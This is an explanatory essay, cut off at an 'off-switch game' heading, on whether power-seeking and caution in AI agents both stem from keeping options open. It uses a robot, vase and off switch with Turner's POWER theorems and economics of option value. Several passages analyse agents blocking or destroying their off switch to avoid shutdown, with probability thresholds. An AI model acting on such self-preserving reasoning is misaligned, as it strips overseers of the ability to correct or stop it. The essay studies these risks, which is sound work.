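# Whether Power-Seeking and Caution in AI Agents Both Come from Keeping Options Open

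## The question and the ideas it needs

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as steering a robot arm or typing commands on a server. People commonly worry that such agents will gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. They also worry that an agent will destroy something nobody can restore, such as a vase or a database, because it is in the way of a task. The two worries may be linked, because an agent that keeps its options open has a motive to gather resources and resist shutdown, but also to avoid causing irreversible damage.

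A robot has to carry a box across a room. The shortest path runs through a stand with a vase on it. An off switch on the wall is within anyone's reach. Tools are locked in a cupboard, and the key hangs on a hook until the caretaker takes it home in the evening. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a similar robot to explain why an agent rewarded only for moving the box will probably knock the vase over. Its goal gives the vase no weight, so even a tiny gain in speed matters more. But if the robot will get another task tomorrow and does not yet know which, it may need the vase or the tools, and it will certainly need to be running. It therefore has a reason to walk round the vase, take the key and block the way to the switch.

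In all three cases the robot protects option value, the worth of still being able to choose later, beyond the worth of what one would choose now. The idea comes from finance. According to EA Forum's *Option value*, environmental economists use it to measure the gain from delaying an irreversible decision, and it depends on uncertainty about future costs and benefits, the chance to learn more, and the freedom to wait. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

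An action is irreversible if the agent cannot return to the earlier state afterward, or can do so only with great difficulty. Caution here means avoiding destructive actions that are irreversible. Power-seeking means choosing actions that leave the agent better able to achieve many different goals, so taking the key and blocking the switch both count.

The *common-cause claim* is that power-seeking and caution both come from the incentive to keep options open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) comes close to this claim in a short passage that discusses a vase and a shutdown as two cases for the same body of theory. The *removal claim* is that suppressing this incentive would remove caution along with power-seeking. This matters to anyone trying to build an agent that does not try to preserve itself. Some proposals go far in that direction. For example,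 *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the goal of being turned off. If the removal claim is right, such a design could produce a robot that lets people switch it off but also breaks a vase by walking into it.

### The robot as a decision process

Most of the formal work on these claims uses the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes its parts. At each time step the agent is in some **state** and picks an **action**, and the environment responds with a new state and a number called the reward. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For the robot, that means its square on the floor, whether the vase is whole, whether the cupboard is open, who has the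 key, and whether the power is on.

A **reward function** is the rule that assigns rewards, which are numbers whose sum the agent tries to make as large as possible. In the textbook's example, a robot that collects empty cans gets 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A **policy** is a plan that gives an action for every state. The **discount rate**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. An **optimal policy** is one that no other policy beats on expected discounted reward. A **terminal state** is one the agent can never leave. Theorists often model shutdown this way, although a real machine may well be switched on again.

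We can now express the robot's three motives as one calculation. Suppose each extra step reduces the robot's reward by 1 and completing tomorrow's task adds 20. The task needs the vase in one case in ten, and a tool from the cupboard in another one in ten. If the robot leaves the switch alone, there is also a one in ten chance that someone turns it off permanently overnight. Going round the vase, fetching the key and blocking the switch each take one extra step. If the robot takes the other two precautions, each one raises its chance of earning the 20 by 10 percentage points, which adds 2 to its expected reward, while the extra step subtracts 1.

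Discounting can reverse all of this. If tomorrow is 100 steps away and γ is 0.999, the future counts for about 90 percent of its full value, each precaution is worth about 1.8, and the optimal policy takes all three. At γ = 0.99, the future counts for about 37 percent, each precaution is worth about 0.7, and the optimal policy takes none. The patient robot is therefore both cautious and power-seeking, while the impatient one breaks the vase and leaves the key and the switch alone. The common-cause claim predicts this pattern, but the example was set up with equal numbers for all three precautions. If the key cost 1 and the detour cost 5, the patient robot would take the key and still break the vase.

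The motives in this sum come from uncertainty about the next task. An agent with a single settled goal can have the same motives if the goal takes long enough and needs the vase, the tools and a running robot.

### How one claim can hold without the other

The removal claim is true in this room. If the robot's total excludes tomorrow's reward, each precaution lowers that total by 1 and adds nothing, so the robot ignores the key, leaves the switch alone and goes through the vase.

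Suppose the designers also deduct 5 for a broken vase. Even without tomorrow's reward, the robot now walks round the vase, because the detour loses it only 1. It still ignores the key and the switch. This makes the removal claim false. The common-cause claim still holds, because it only requires that the incentive to keep options open can produce both behaviours, and it allows caution to have other sources.

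There are several candidates for a second source. Amodei and colleagues point out that a designer can penalise a known hazard directly, but nobody can list every sort of "vase" in advance. They also suggest making the agent uncertain about its reward function, with a prior belief that random changes to the world are more likely bad than good. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add hard constraints, and human oversight through demonstrations or feedback. A language model might also pick up caution from examples of careful people, without calculating anything about the future.

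A second source of caution need not make an agent careful about the same things as the source it replaces. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that infers what a person, Alice, wants from how she has left a room. If a vase stands nowhere near any path Alice would sensibly have taken, the robot learns nothing about her wishes from finding it intact, and breaks it. An agent penalised for making states unreachable goes round the same vase. So the removal claim can be partly true, because some caution might remain without the incentive while the rest disappears.

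Engineers might go further than removing the incentive and penalize the agent for having influence, which could be worse than losing caution. Amodei and colleagues warn that a naive version of this penalty could lead an agent to destroy a vase *in order to* remove the option of breaking it later. Such an agent would seek out the vase, whereas a robot with no stake in the future breaks it only when it is in the way.

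More hopefully, engineers might be able to suppress only part of the incentive. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes optionality in the power-seeking literature as "reaching and holding" states from which more future goals remain achievable. The key seems to be an example of reaching and the vase an example of holding, so a penalty on gaining options might leave caution intact. Whether self-protection counts as reaching or holding depends on the baseline, the course of events against which one measures the agent's effects. A robot that blocks the switch only holds on to what it had if the baseline is the start of the day, but it gains a future it would otherwise have risked losing if the baseline is what would have happened had it done nothing.

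### Three ways to count options

"Options" has a loose meaning in ordinary speech, and researchers have made it precise in at least three ways.

*Reachability* asks which states the agent can get to, and how fast. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. With γ set to 1, this is simply the best achievable probability of ever arriving. Once the vase is in pieces, every state with a whole vase has reachability zero. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, use a box instead: pushed into a corner it stays there for good, while pushed sideways along open floor it can come back. Even the sideways push is not perfectly reversible, as Krakovna and colleagues note, since the agent ends up on the other side of the box after returning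 it. Strictly speaking the starting state is gone. Whether anyone should mind is a judgment about which features of a state matter, and the formula does not supply it.

*Attainable utility* is how well the agent could do at a given goal if it started pursuing that goal now. Turner and colleagues average this over many goals, with some adjustments, to get the measure they call POWER. Reachability is close to a special case in which each goal is to reach one particular state.

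The third measure, *empowerment*, is how much influence the agent's actions can have on its future states, measured in bits. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach within a fixed number of steps. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates this result from Salge and colleagues.

The room example shows where the three agree. Suppose the room has ten floor squares, a vase that is whole or broken, and a cupboard that is open or shut, which makes forty possible arrangements while the robot is running. If the vase is whole and the robot is holding the key, it can bring about all forty, given enough time. Breaking the vase, or giving up the key while the cupboard is shut, halves that number and so lowers empowerment by exactly one bit. After a permanent shutdown, only one arrangement remains and empowerment is zero, which Salge and colleagues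 treat as equivalent to the agent's death.

These senses of having options can diverge once goals are considered. Adding a thousand loose beads to the cupboard would vastly increase the number of arrangements the robot can reach, but would hardly make it better at any task a person would set. Conversely, a large effect can count as very few options. Amodei and colleagues observe that a button that can cut the power to a million houses counts as a single bit. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a version of the same point for an assistant that maximises a person's influence. It can prefer an interface with broad control over things irrelevant to every goal to one that lets the person attain any goal they might have. A finding about options in one of these senses therefore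 needs a further argument before it supports a claim about another. This matters in practice for caution, because if no goal on the list involves flowers, a measure based on goals may count no loss when the vase breaks, while a count of states always does.

### Whose options

So far the options have all been the robot's, but people mind about the vase because they can no longer use it. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, asked Alex Turner why a method for avoiding side effects should track the robot's loss of ability and not the owner's. Turner answered that the robot's is easier to track, because a designer knows what actions a robot has available, whereas a person's are hard to write down. Turner added that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do what they would want, then the abilities it retains limit how badly things can go for them. Turner conceded that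 the robot's abilities don't match its owner's exactly, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

The condition about correction matters because a robot that guards its own options doesn't always guard its owner's. It does in the case of the vase, since both lose options when the vase breaks. But if the robot blocks the switch, it preserves its own future choices by taking one away from the people in the room. With the key, the robot locks the caretaker out if it takes the only one, but not if it cuts a copy. Keeping options open can cause trouble even without a struggle for control, because people close off options on purpose. Somebody eating lunch makes the state "lunch on the plate" unreachable, so an agent that aims to keep states reachable has a reason to interfere.

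The common-cause claim concerns the agent's own options, but caution could also have another source. A robot could be indifferent to its own future and still act to preserve the options of the people around it. If it had a sound idea of what those people can do and might want, it would have reason to spare the vase and leave the switch alone.

### What would count as evidence

Seeing both behaviours in one agent is weak support for the common-cause claim, because a system trained on human writing could have learned ambition from some texts and carefulness from others. Better evidence would come from changing only the incentive to keep options open, for example by lengthening the time horizon or widening the range of possible future tasks, and finding that power-seeking and caution rise together. A theorem could also support the claim if it showed that one condition on the environment implies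 both behaviours for most goals. The claim would be weaker if the incentive reliably produced power-seeking but did not reduce breakage.

A sharper test sets the two motives against each other. Suppose the cupboard key is inside the vase, and the vase's neck is too narrow for the key to come out. An agent that spares things only to preserve its options should smash the vase whenever the cupboard offers more options than the vase does. An agent that still hesitates has some other reason for its caution, which casts some doubt on the removal claim.

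Testing the removal claim means suppressing the agent's incentive to keep its options open, keeping the task the same, and comparing how much the agent destroys before and after. More destruction afterward would support the claim, as long as the suppression did not also damage the agent's skill or its other training. An agent that accepts shutdown, leaves the key on its hook and still walks round the vase would be a counterexample. Incidents in which deployed agents wiped out data are harder to use as evidence. They show that caution was missing or too weak at that moment, but they bear on the removal claim only if someone knows whether the agent had this incentive and whether anything had suppressed it.

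## What the power-seeking theorems say about breaking things

Turner and colleagues come closest to a theorem that supports the common-cause claim. They derive general results about Markov decision processes, then apply one to the vase example and another to shutdown.

### How POWER works

POWER is attainable utility averaged over many goals, with two adjustments. Write V*(s, γ) for the most discounted reward the agent can expect under a reward function R if it starts in state s. Turner and colleagues subtract the reward for the state the agent is already in, because it has no control over that. They also rescale the total, because it would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. This gives

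POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent can reach any of n end states in one step and stay there for good, it will pick the one with the highest reward. Its POWER is then the expected maximum of the n rewards, which is n/(n + 1) at any discount rate.

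The robot now starts at the door of the room. It can walk round the vase, knock it over, or switch itself off. One step later it settles into an end state. If it walked round, it can still choose to smash the vase.

| First move | End states still open | POWER afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Walk round the vase | Vase on its stand, pieces on the floor, pieces in the bin | 3/4 |
| Knock the vase over | Pieces on the floor, pieces in the bin | 2/3 |
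| Switch off | Off | 1/2 |

Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, sliding the vase along its stand therefore changes the robot's POWER by at most 0.01. So a patient agent loses a lot of POWER only through moves it cannot quickly undo.

### What "most reward functions" means

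These values depend on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be off, the off state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold whatever goals one starts with. They define the *orbit* of a reward function as the set of all reward functions made by reshuffling its numbers among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the first as favour the second.

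The proof pairs up goals. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 0.9 to the moment just after the robot knocks the vase over, 0.1 to the moment just after it walks round, 0.8 to pieces on the floor, and less than 0.8 to every other end state. A robot with this goal knocks the vase over. If we swap the 0.9 and the 0.1, it walks round instead. Every goal that favours knocking the vase over can be turned into one that favours walking round by the same swap, and no two goals turn into the same one, so at least half of all goals favour walking round. Goals that give the highest reward to a whole vase raise that share further, since a patient robot with such a goal walks round whichever of the two moments has the higher reward.

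The vote gives every member of an orbit equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some reward functions may be more likely than others in practice.

### The vase and the off switch

Proposition 6.9, on keeping options open, generalises this swap. Suppose the futures open to the agent after action a include a relabelled copy of those open after action b. Then a tends to seek more POWER than b if the agent cannot return to its starting state after b. And a tends to be optimal over b if the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them. Both results hold at every discount rate.

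In their one sentence about the vase, Turner and colleagues write that the proposition "suggests" that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it immediately, since doing so would strictly reduce the available options. They do not check whether a particular room meets the proposition's conditions, and an ordinary room could easily fail to. For example, if the robot can go to the window first and come back to the vase later, it has a third way of reaching the states with a broken vase. They themselves describe the symmetries the proposition needs as hard to satisfy.

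The result used for shutdown is easier to apply but covers only agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. This is the limiting case as γ approaches 1, where all that matters is the state or loop of states in which the agent ends up. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes. If one contains a relabelled copy of the other, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes, the agent tends to end up in the larger set. Corollary 6.14 follows from this: for any single state in which an agent can stay for ever, most goals lead the agent to end up somewhere else.

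An agent that is switched off can never leave that state, so it can end up in a different one only by never switching off. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring system.

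Together these results are the strongest formal support for the common-cause claim. In the room, walking round the vase leaves three end states open, and this makes it better for most goals than either knocking the vase over or switching off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, makes the link more direct in a chapter on side effects. It considers an agent that acts before it learns its reward function, and proves that the value of the agent's early behaviour reduces to a trade-off between average reward and POWER. Such an agent would avoid breaking the vase for the same reason it would seek power.

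### Delaying the damage or preventing it

The parallel between the vase and the off switch is weaker than it looks. The argument below follows from Turner and colleagues' theorems, though they do not make it themselves.

The remark about the vase concerns breaking it *immediately*. For the two goals that differ only by swapped numbers, the swap delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. With the first goal, the robot knocks the vase over at once. With the second, it walks round the vase, then turns back and breaks it, because pieces on the floor are still the best end state.

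With random rewards and γ close to 1, each of the four end states is best for a quarter of all goals. A quarter of robots therefore switch themselves off, a quarter leave the vase whole for good, and half break it. Half of those that break it do so at once, and the other half walk round first. So three quarters of robots avoid shutdown, but only a third of those leave the vase whole, even though walking round gives them the most POWER.

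The contrast is sharper in a larger room, such as the earlier example with forty arrangements, half of which have a broken vase. If we add the off state, a very patient robot with random rewards has a 20 in 41 chance (about 49 percent) of ending up with a broken vase and a 1 in 41 chance (about 2 percent) of ending up off. Theorem 6.13 leads to the same conclusion without assuming that rewards are random. Relabelling can swap the whole-vase arrangements with the broken-vase ones, so the robot doesn't tend towards either. If we also count the different ways the pieces could lie on the floor, far more arrangements have a broken vase than a whole one, and the theorem implies that the robot will tend to break the vase.

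Corollary 6.14 also applies to any single arrangement with the vase whole, such as the room exactly as the robot found it. Most goals lead the robot away from that arrangement too, but the robot can pass through it and move on, which it can't do once it is off.

Shutdown also lowers POWER much more than breaking the vase does. For a very patient robot in the larger room, POWER is 40/41 with the vase whole, 20/21 with it broken and 1/2 after shutdown. Breaking the vase therefore lowers POWER by about 0.02, and shutdown lowers it by about 0.48. The more a robot can do in its environment, the less its POWER depends on any one object, while the reduction from shutdown stays close to a half.

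The theorems support even a delay in breaking things only if waiting loses the agent little reward. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour. One move leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a position with 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of random goals. The same thing can happen in the room with the vase. Suppose that a robot gets the same reward while walking round the vase as it would for leaving it whole for good, and that it needs an extra step to come back and knock it over. Any patient robot that would rather end up with pieces then breaks the vase straight away. If the vase is whole in one end state and broken in two, two thirds of the robots that stay on do this.

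All of these robots know their own goals from the start, and only the observer is uncertain about them. A robot that kept expecting new goals might put off the damage indefinitely.

### When breaking something keeps more options open

Breaking something never adds to the states an agent can eventually reach. Before the robot smashes the vase, it can already reach every state it could reach afterward, because it can smash the vase on the way. But breaking something can leave the agent with more options than leaving it intact would, if an opportunity is about to disappear.

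In the earlier case of the key inside the vase, suppose the caretaker is about to take the vase home. If the robot does nothing, it will have two end states to choose from and a POWER of 2/3. If it smashes the vase and takes the key, it will have four different ones and a POWER of 4/5. Theorem 6.13 then implies that smashing the vase is better for most goals, even though the same reasoning earlier supported protecting it.

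The off switch is a more worrying case. Suppose that smashing it, like breaking the vase, would cut the number of arrangements the robot can reach from forty to twenty. If the robot leaves the switch alone, a person will use it to turn the robot off permanently with probability p. The robot's expected POWER is then (1 − p) × 40/41 + p × 1/2, compared with 20/21 if it smashes the switch. Smashing it gives more POWER when p is above about 5 percent. In a smaller room, where smashing the switch cuts the number from six to three, p would have to be above 30 percent. So an agent that seeks POWER has more reason to destroy an off switch when it has more to lose from shutdown.

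This suggests that the incentive to keep options open produces resistance to shutdown more reliably than it produces caution, but it doesn't refute the claim that power-seeking and caution both come from that incentive.

### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Several philosophers doubt that we can infer much about real agents from these results. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes something being useful for many goals from many agents pursuing it. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too.

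This distinction is less of a problem for the theorems than for informal arguments, because the theorems are about what optimal agents choose. Thorstad's objection to reshuffling goals is more serious. An agent acts on its own reward function, not a reshuffled one. Thorstad describes an agent for which shutdown is worth 3 and no other state is worth more than 2, so it will switch itself off. With most reshuffled versions of that reward function, it would not, but this matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them instead.

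Thorstad doubts that an agent could end up with reshuffled values if its designers trained it reasonably well. Similarly, a person who helps an old lady across the street is not just lucky to lack the values that would favour robbing her. In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that we need to know what will happen given the choices designers will really make. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

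Thorstad also shows that the theorems' results depend heavily on how a model divides the world into states. In the "Dreamland Problem", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, replaces the single off state. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going in. If a sophisticated agent would realise that all these states are much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to how agents would treat shutdown. The vase example has the same problem, because the result depends on whether the modeller counts the broken pieces as one arrangement or as thousands.

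These objections make both behaviours harder to predict, but they do not show that the two have different causes. They may weaken the case for caution more, because another argument for avoiding shutdown does not involve counting goals. Clark points out that if a goal takes time to achieve, shutting down too early necessarily makes the agent less successful. This argument gives less support to caution about breaking a vase, because few tasks require a vase, while most require a running robot.

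The objections also suggest that moral judgment could be a separate source of caution. Thorstad notes that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, whereas the agents in these theorems usually have no moral understanding or motivation. An agent that acted on such judgments could spare the vase because it belongs to someone. Removing the agent's incentive to keep options open would then leave some of its caution in place, contrary to the removal claim.

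### How strong the bias is

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent called Sia has random desires. Gallow finds that these desires would make Sia somewhat more likely to choose actions that allow more choices later, but finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources.

In one of Gallow's examples, Sia sees a different prize every day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Sia will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be Sia's favorite. If there are five prizes and Sia is equally likely to prefer any of them, the chance that Sia takes the first is only one in five. But Sia eventually takes a prize, so, as with the vase, a preference for keeping options open only delays an irreversible choice.

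In another example, Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If Sia survives, the same choice comes up again. Gallow finds that if Sia picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, Sia is much more likely to play than to choose safety, because many more plans begin with playing. The effect is weaker if Sia decides one step at a time while anticipating later choices. Either way, a bias towards having more choices is not the same as a bias towards avoiding irreversible losses.

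Gallow also points out that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People picking a number between one and one billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to choose either. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow described two opposing biases. Sia is more likely to choose a plan that involves seeking power because there are more such plans, but less likely to because these plans leave more to chance. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger in the case under discussion. Clark, who defends the view that agents have an incentive to weaken human control, concedes that a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

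### An argument that does not need reshuffling

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers an argument that avoids some of these problems. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can choose from. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some more, then an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with the larger set, because it can never do worse there and for some goals it will do better. The proof does not rely on reshuffling goals or counting states, so the result is the same whether the modeller treats the broken pieces as one arrangement or as thousands.

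Tarsney applies this to survival. A surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, so survival gives it at least as many options. Tarsney does not discuss vases, but the same reasoning applies. A robot that has not yet broken the vase can still get any outcome that breaking it would allow, as long as it loses nothing by waiting. The same argument covers both surviving and leaving the vase alone for now. This supports the common-cause claim better than the theorems about reshuffled goals do, although it gives the robot a reason only to delay breaking the vase.

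Tarsney finds support for a survival bias where Gallow does not, partly because they define outcomes differently. For Gallow, different choices always lead to different outcomes, so being dead and being alive but idle are never the same outcome, and an agent might care which it is. Tarsney allows them to count as the same. Similarly, a robot that cares only about how the room ends up loses nothing by breaking the vase on Tuesday instead of Monday, but if it cares which day the vase breaks, waiting until Tuesday takes away an option.

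Tarsney also proves that power does not always predict what an agent will choose. Most real decisions involve giving up some options to get others, and no complete ranking of positions by power can predict these choices for every distribution of random goals. For example, an agent might choose between two positions, each with the same ten possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and make the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, with a 1/12 chance for each of the rest.

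If an agent thinks nine outcomes are perfect and one is terrible, it will rule out the terrible one. If it thinks only one outcome is any good, it will prefer a 1/4 chance of getting it to a 1/9 chance. Smashing a vase to get a key could involve the same kind of trade-off. Keeping the vase whole might protect the robot against one bad outcome, while getting the tools in the cupboard might improve its chances of one good outcome. We would need to know something about the robot's goals to say which it would choose.

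An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, which Tarsney defines as being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would find this tempting and might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it, so an agent with such a chance would probably be willing to break many things in the process.

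### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues' theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the full state. They expect their main conclusions to apply more widely, but note that trained agents are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide some information. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. According to Clark, later work extended the theory to a much broader class of decision-makers. In a 2023 paper, Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that learns a goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is also mathematical rather than experimental, and the conclusion Clark reports is about shutdown, not breaking things.

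An agent's limited knowledge could also affect the two behaviours differently. Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER, based on the best policy the agent knows instead of the best one possible. They point out that you could in theory pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. By this measure, a robot that does not know how to use a vase loses almost no POWER by breaking it. It needs to know much less to work out that it can do nothing once it is off. An agent with limited knowledge might therefore resist shutdown while having little reason to be careful with things it does not understand.

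## Keeping options open because of uncertainty, and because of a goal

Ignorance can also make an agent more careful. A robot that does not know what the vase is for may do well to keep its options open by leaving the vase alone until it finds out, because what it learns may change what it wants to do. A robot that already knows it will need the vase tomorrow has a different reason to protect it. The two may behave alike today but respond differently to new information.

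### Waiting to learn

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of waiting to learn before making decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered irreversible development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Henry's result, as Rauchs and Willinger (1996) state it in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, is that a rational agent that expects more information before its later choices will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger found strong support for this in an experiment with human subjects.

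Suppose a planner can clear a forest now or preserve it. Clearing it now yields 2 immediately and 5 later. A planner who preserves it can later either clear it, which yields 5, or keep it. Keeping it will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability.

If the planner learns nothing before the second choice, preserving the forest now is worth 5 on average, whether the planner later keeps it or clears it. Clearing it now is worth 7, so that is the better choice. But if the planner will know the forest's worth before the second choice, the planner can keep it in the good case, for 10, and clear it in the bad case, for 5. Preserving it now is then worth 7.5 on average, which is more than 7. The difference between 7.5 and 5 is the forest's *quasi-option value*, the part of option value that comes from learning.

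Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If D is the later value of developing and P the later value of preserving,

quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

The first term is what the planner can expect from choosing after learning, and the second is what it can expect from choosing on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because the planner can always ignore what it learns. The difference also doesn't depend on risk aversion, since this planner cares only about averages. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value here only because the planner learns by waiting.

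Learning a little more may not justify waiting. If a survey of the forest is right three times in four, preserving the forest is worth only 6.25, and the planner should still clear it now. Waiting is the better choice only if the survey is right at least nine times in ten.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe the quantity as a shadow tax on development. A planner who compares averages can reach the right decision by deducting 2.5 from the 7 for clearing now, which leaves 4.5, less than the 5 for waiting. The tax can be too small to change the decision. If clearing yielded 3 immediately instead of 2, it would be worth 8, more than the 7.5 for waiting even when perfect information is coming. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher to show that they also accepted that an irreversible action may still be the right one.

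Fisher and Hanemann also discuss cases where information comes only from development, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. Such cases strengthen the argument for some development. Suppose that clearing any part of the forest reveals what the rest is worth. Clearing a tenth is then worth 7.45 in total, compared with 7 for clearing everything and 5 for clearing nothing. An uncertain agent could have the same reason to break one vase to learn about the others. Fisher and Hanemann think this kind of learning is uncommon in decisions about nature, where the main uncertainty is usually about what preservation is worth, and biologists can study plants without cutting them down.

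### Valuing a set of choices

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) starts from preferences instead of probabilities. A person first picks a set of options and later chooses one thing from it. Someone with a preference for flexibility never ranks a set below any of its subsets, and may rank two sets combined above either one alone. In the forest example, the option to clear the forest later and the option to keep it are each worth 5. Having both is worth 7.5 to a planner who will learn more, but only 5 to one who will not.

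Kreps proved that, given one further consistency condition, such a person chooses as if uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a set A takes the form

v(A) = Σ over s of max over x in A of u(x, s),

where each s is a possible future state of mind and u(x, s) is how good option x would be in that state.

An agent that acts "as if" it is uncertain may not be, because the same sum also describes an agent that knows it will face several occasions, each needing a different thing. Suppose one robot might need either the vase or a spanner tomorrow, and another will certainly need the vase on Monday and the spanner on Tuesday. Both can rank every cupboard of supplies in the same order. An observer could tell them apart by giving them information about what they will need. The first robot would lose interest in the vase if it learned that it needed only the spanner, whereas the second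 already knows what it will need.

### When learning favours using things up

Expecting to learn more does not always favour holding back. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares decision makers who are equally uncertain now but expect different amounts of information later. If the choice is all or nothing, as with the forest, better information can only strengthen the case for waiting. Epstein also finds that a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for roads will pave less in the first period the more they expect to learn.

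The result does not always hold for savings. A person who will soon learn more about investments has a reason to spend less today, because spending is irreversible. But good information will also make them better off later, which is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, the first effect is stronger if people readily shift spending between periods, and the second is stronger if they strongly prefer to spend evenly.

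Suppose a person divides their wealth between spending in three periods. Savings keep their value from the first period to the second, but anything saved in the second period either quadruples or shrinks to a quarter by the third, with equal probability. If the person's satisfaction in each period is the square root of what they spend, they save 71.9 percent of their wealth in the first period when they won't learn the return before deciding how much to save in the second, and 73.8 percent when they will. If their satisfaction is instead minus one divided by what they spend, expecting to learn the return reduces their first-period savings from 71.1 percent to 70.3 percent.

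Epstein finds similar ambiguity for a firm that must buy machines before it hires workers. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that there are fewer exceptions than this suggests. Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so waiting can be better even when the condition fails. They also define flexibility differently, by how close the first decision is to the one that would leave the most freedom later. They accept that some exceptions remain, but call them special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one such exception, a strong reluctance to shift consumption between periods.

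These results suggest that uncertainty gives AI agents more reason for some forms of power-seeking than for others. Gathering resources is like saving, in that expecting to learn more can favour doing either more or less of it. Breaking a vase and being permanently shut down are both like clearing the forest, because each is an all-or-nothing loss of later choices. An agent that expects to learn more about its own goal therefore has a reason to avoid both.

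### What certainty removes

If the planner knows from the start that the forest will be worth 10, preserving it yields 10 and clearing it yields 7. If the planner knows it will be worth 0, clearing it now yields 7 and preserving it yields 5. The quasi-option value is zero in both cases. The first planner protects the forest more firmly than an uncertain one would, but only because the forest itself is valuable.

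The same thing happens to the robot with the box. Tomorrow's task was worth 20, with a one in ten chance of needing the vase and a one in ten chance of needing a tool. Suppose the robot finds out today what the task will be. In eight cases out of ten the task needs neither, so the robot walks through the vase and leaves the key on its hook. But it still blocks the switch, because it has to be running whatever the task is, and it gains 2 in expected reward by blocking the switch and loses only 1. In these cases, knowing the task removes the robot's caution and its reason to take the key, but not its reason to block the switch, which is the more worrying form of power-seeking.

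In the other two cases, certainty strengthens the robot's motive to protect one object and removes its motive to protect the other. A robot that knows it will need the vase would do a great deal to keep it intact. A goal can therefore make a robot cautious too, but only about what it needs to reach that goal.

The power-seeking theorems are about agents whose goals are already settled. When a theorem implies that most robots walk round the vase at first, it is because most of them have goals that favour going round.

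The agent in Turner's thesis acts before it learns its reward function, so it is uncertain about its goal, and a loss of POWER matters to the agent itself. This gives it a motive for caution, though a weak one in a rich environment. In the room with forty arrangements, staying on would matter to it about twenty times as much as the vase.

### The off-switch game

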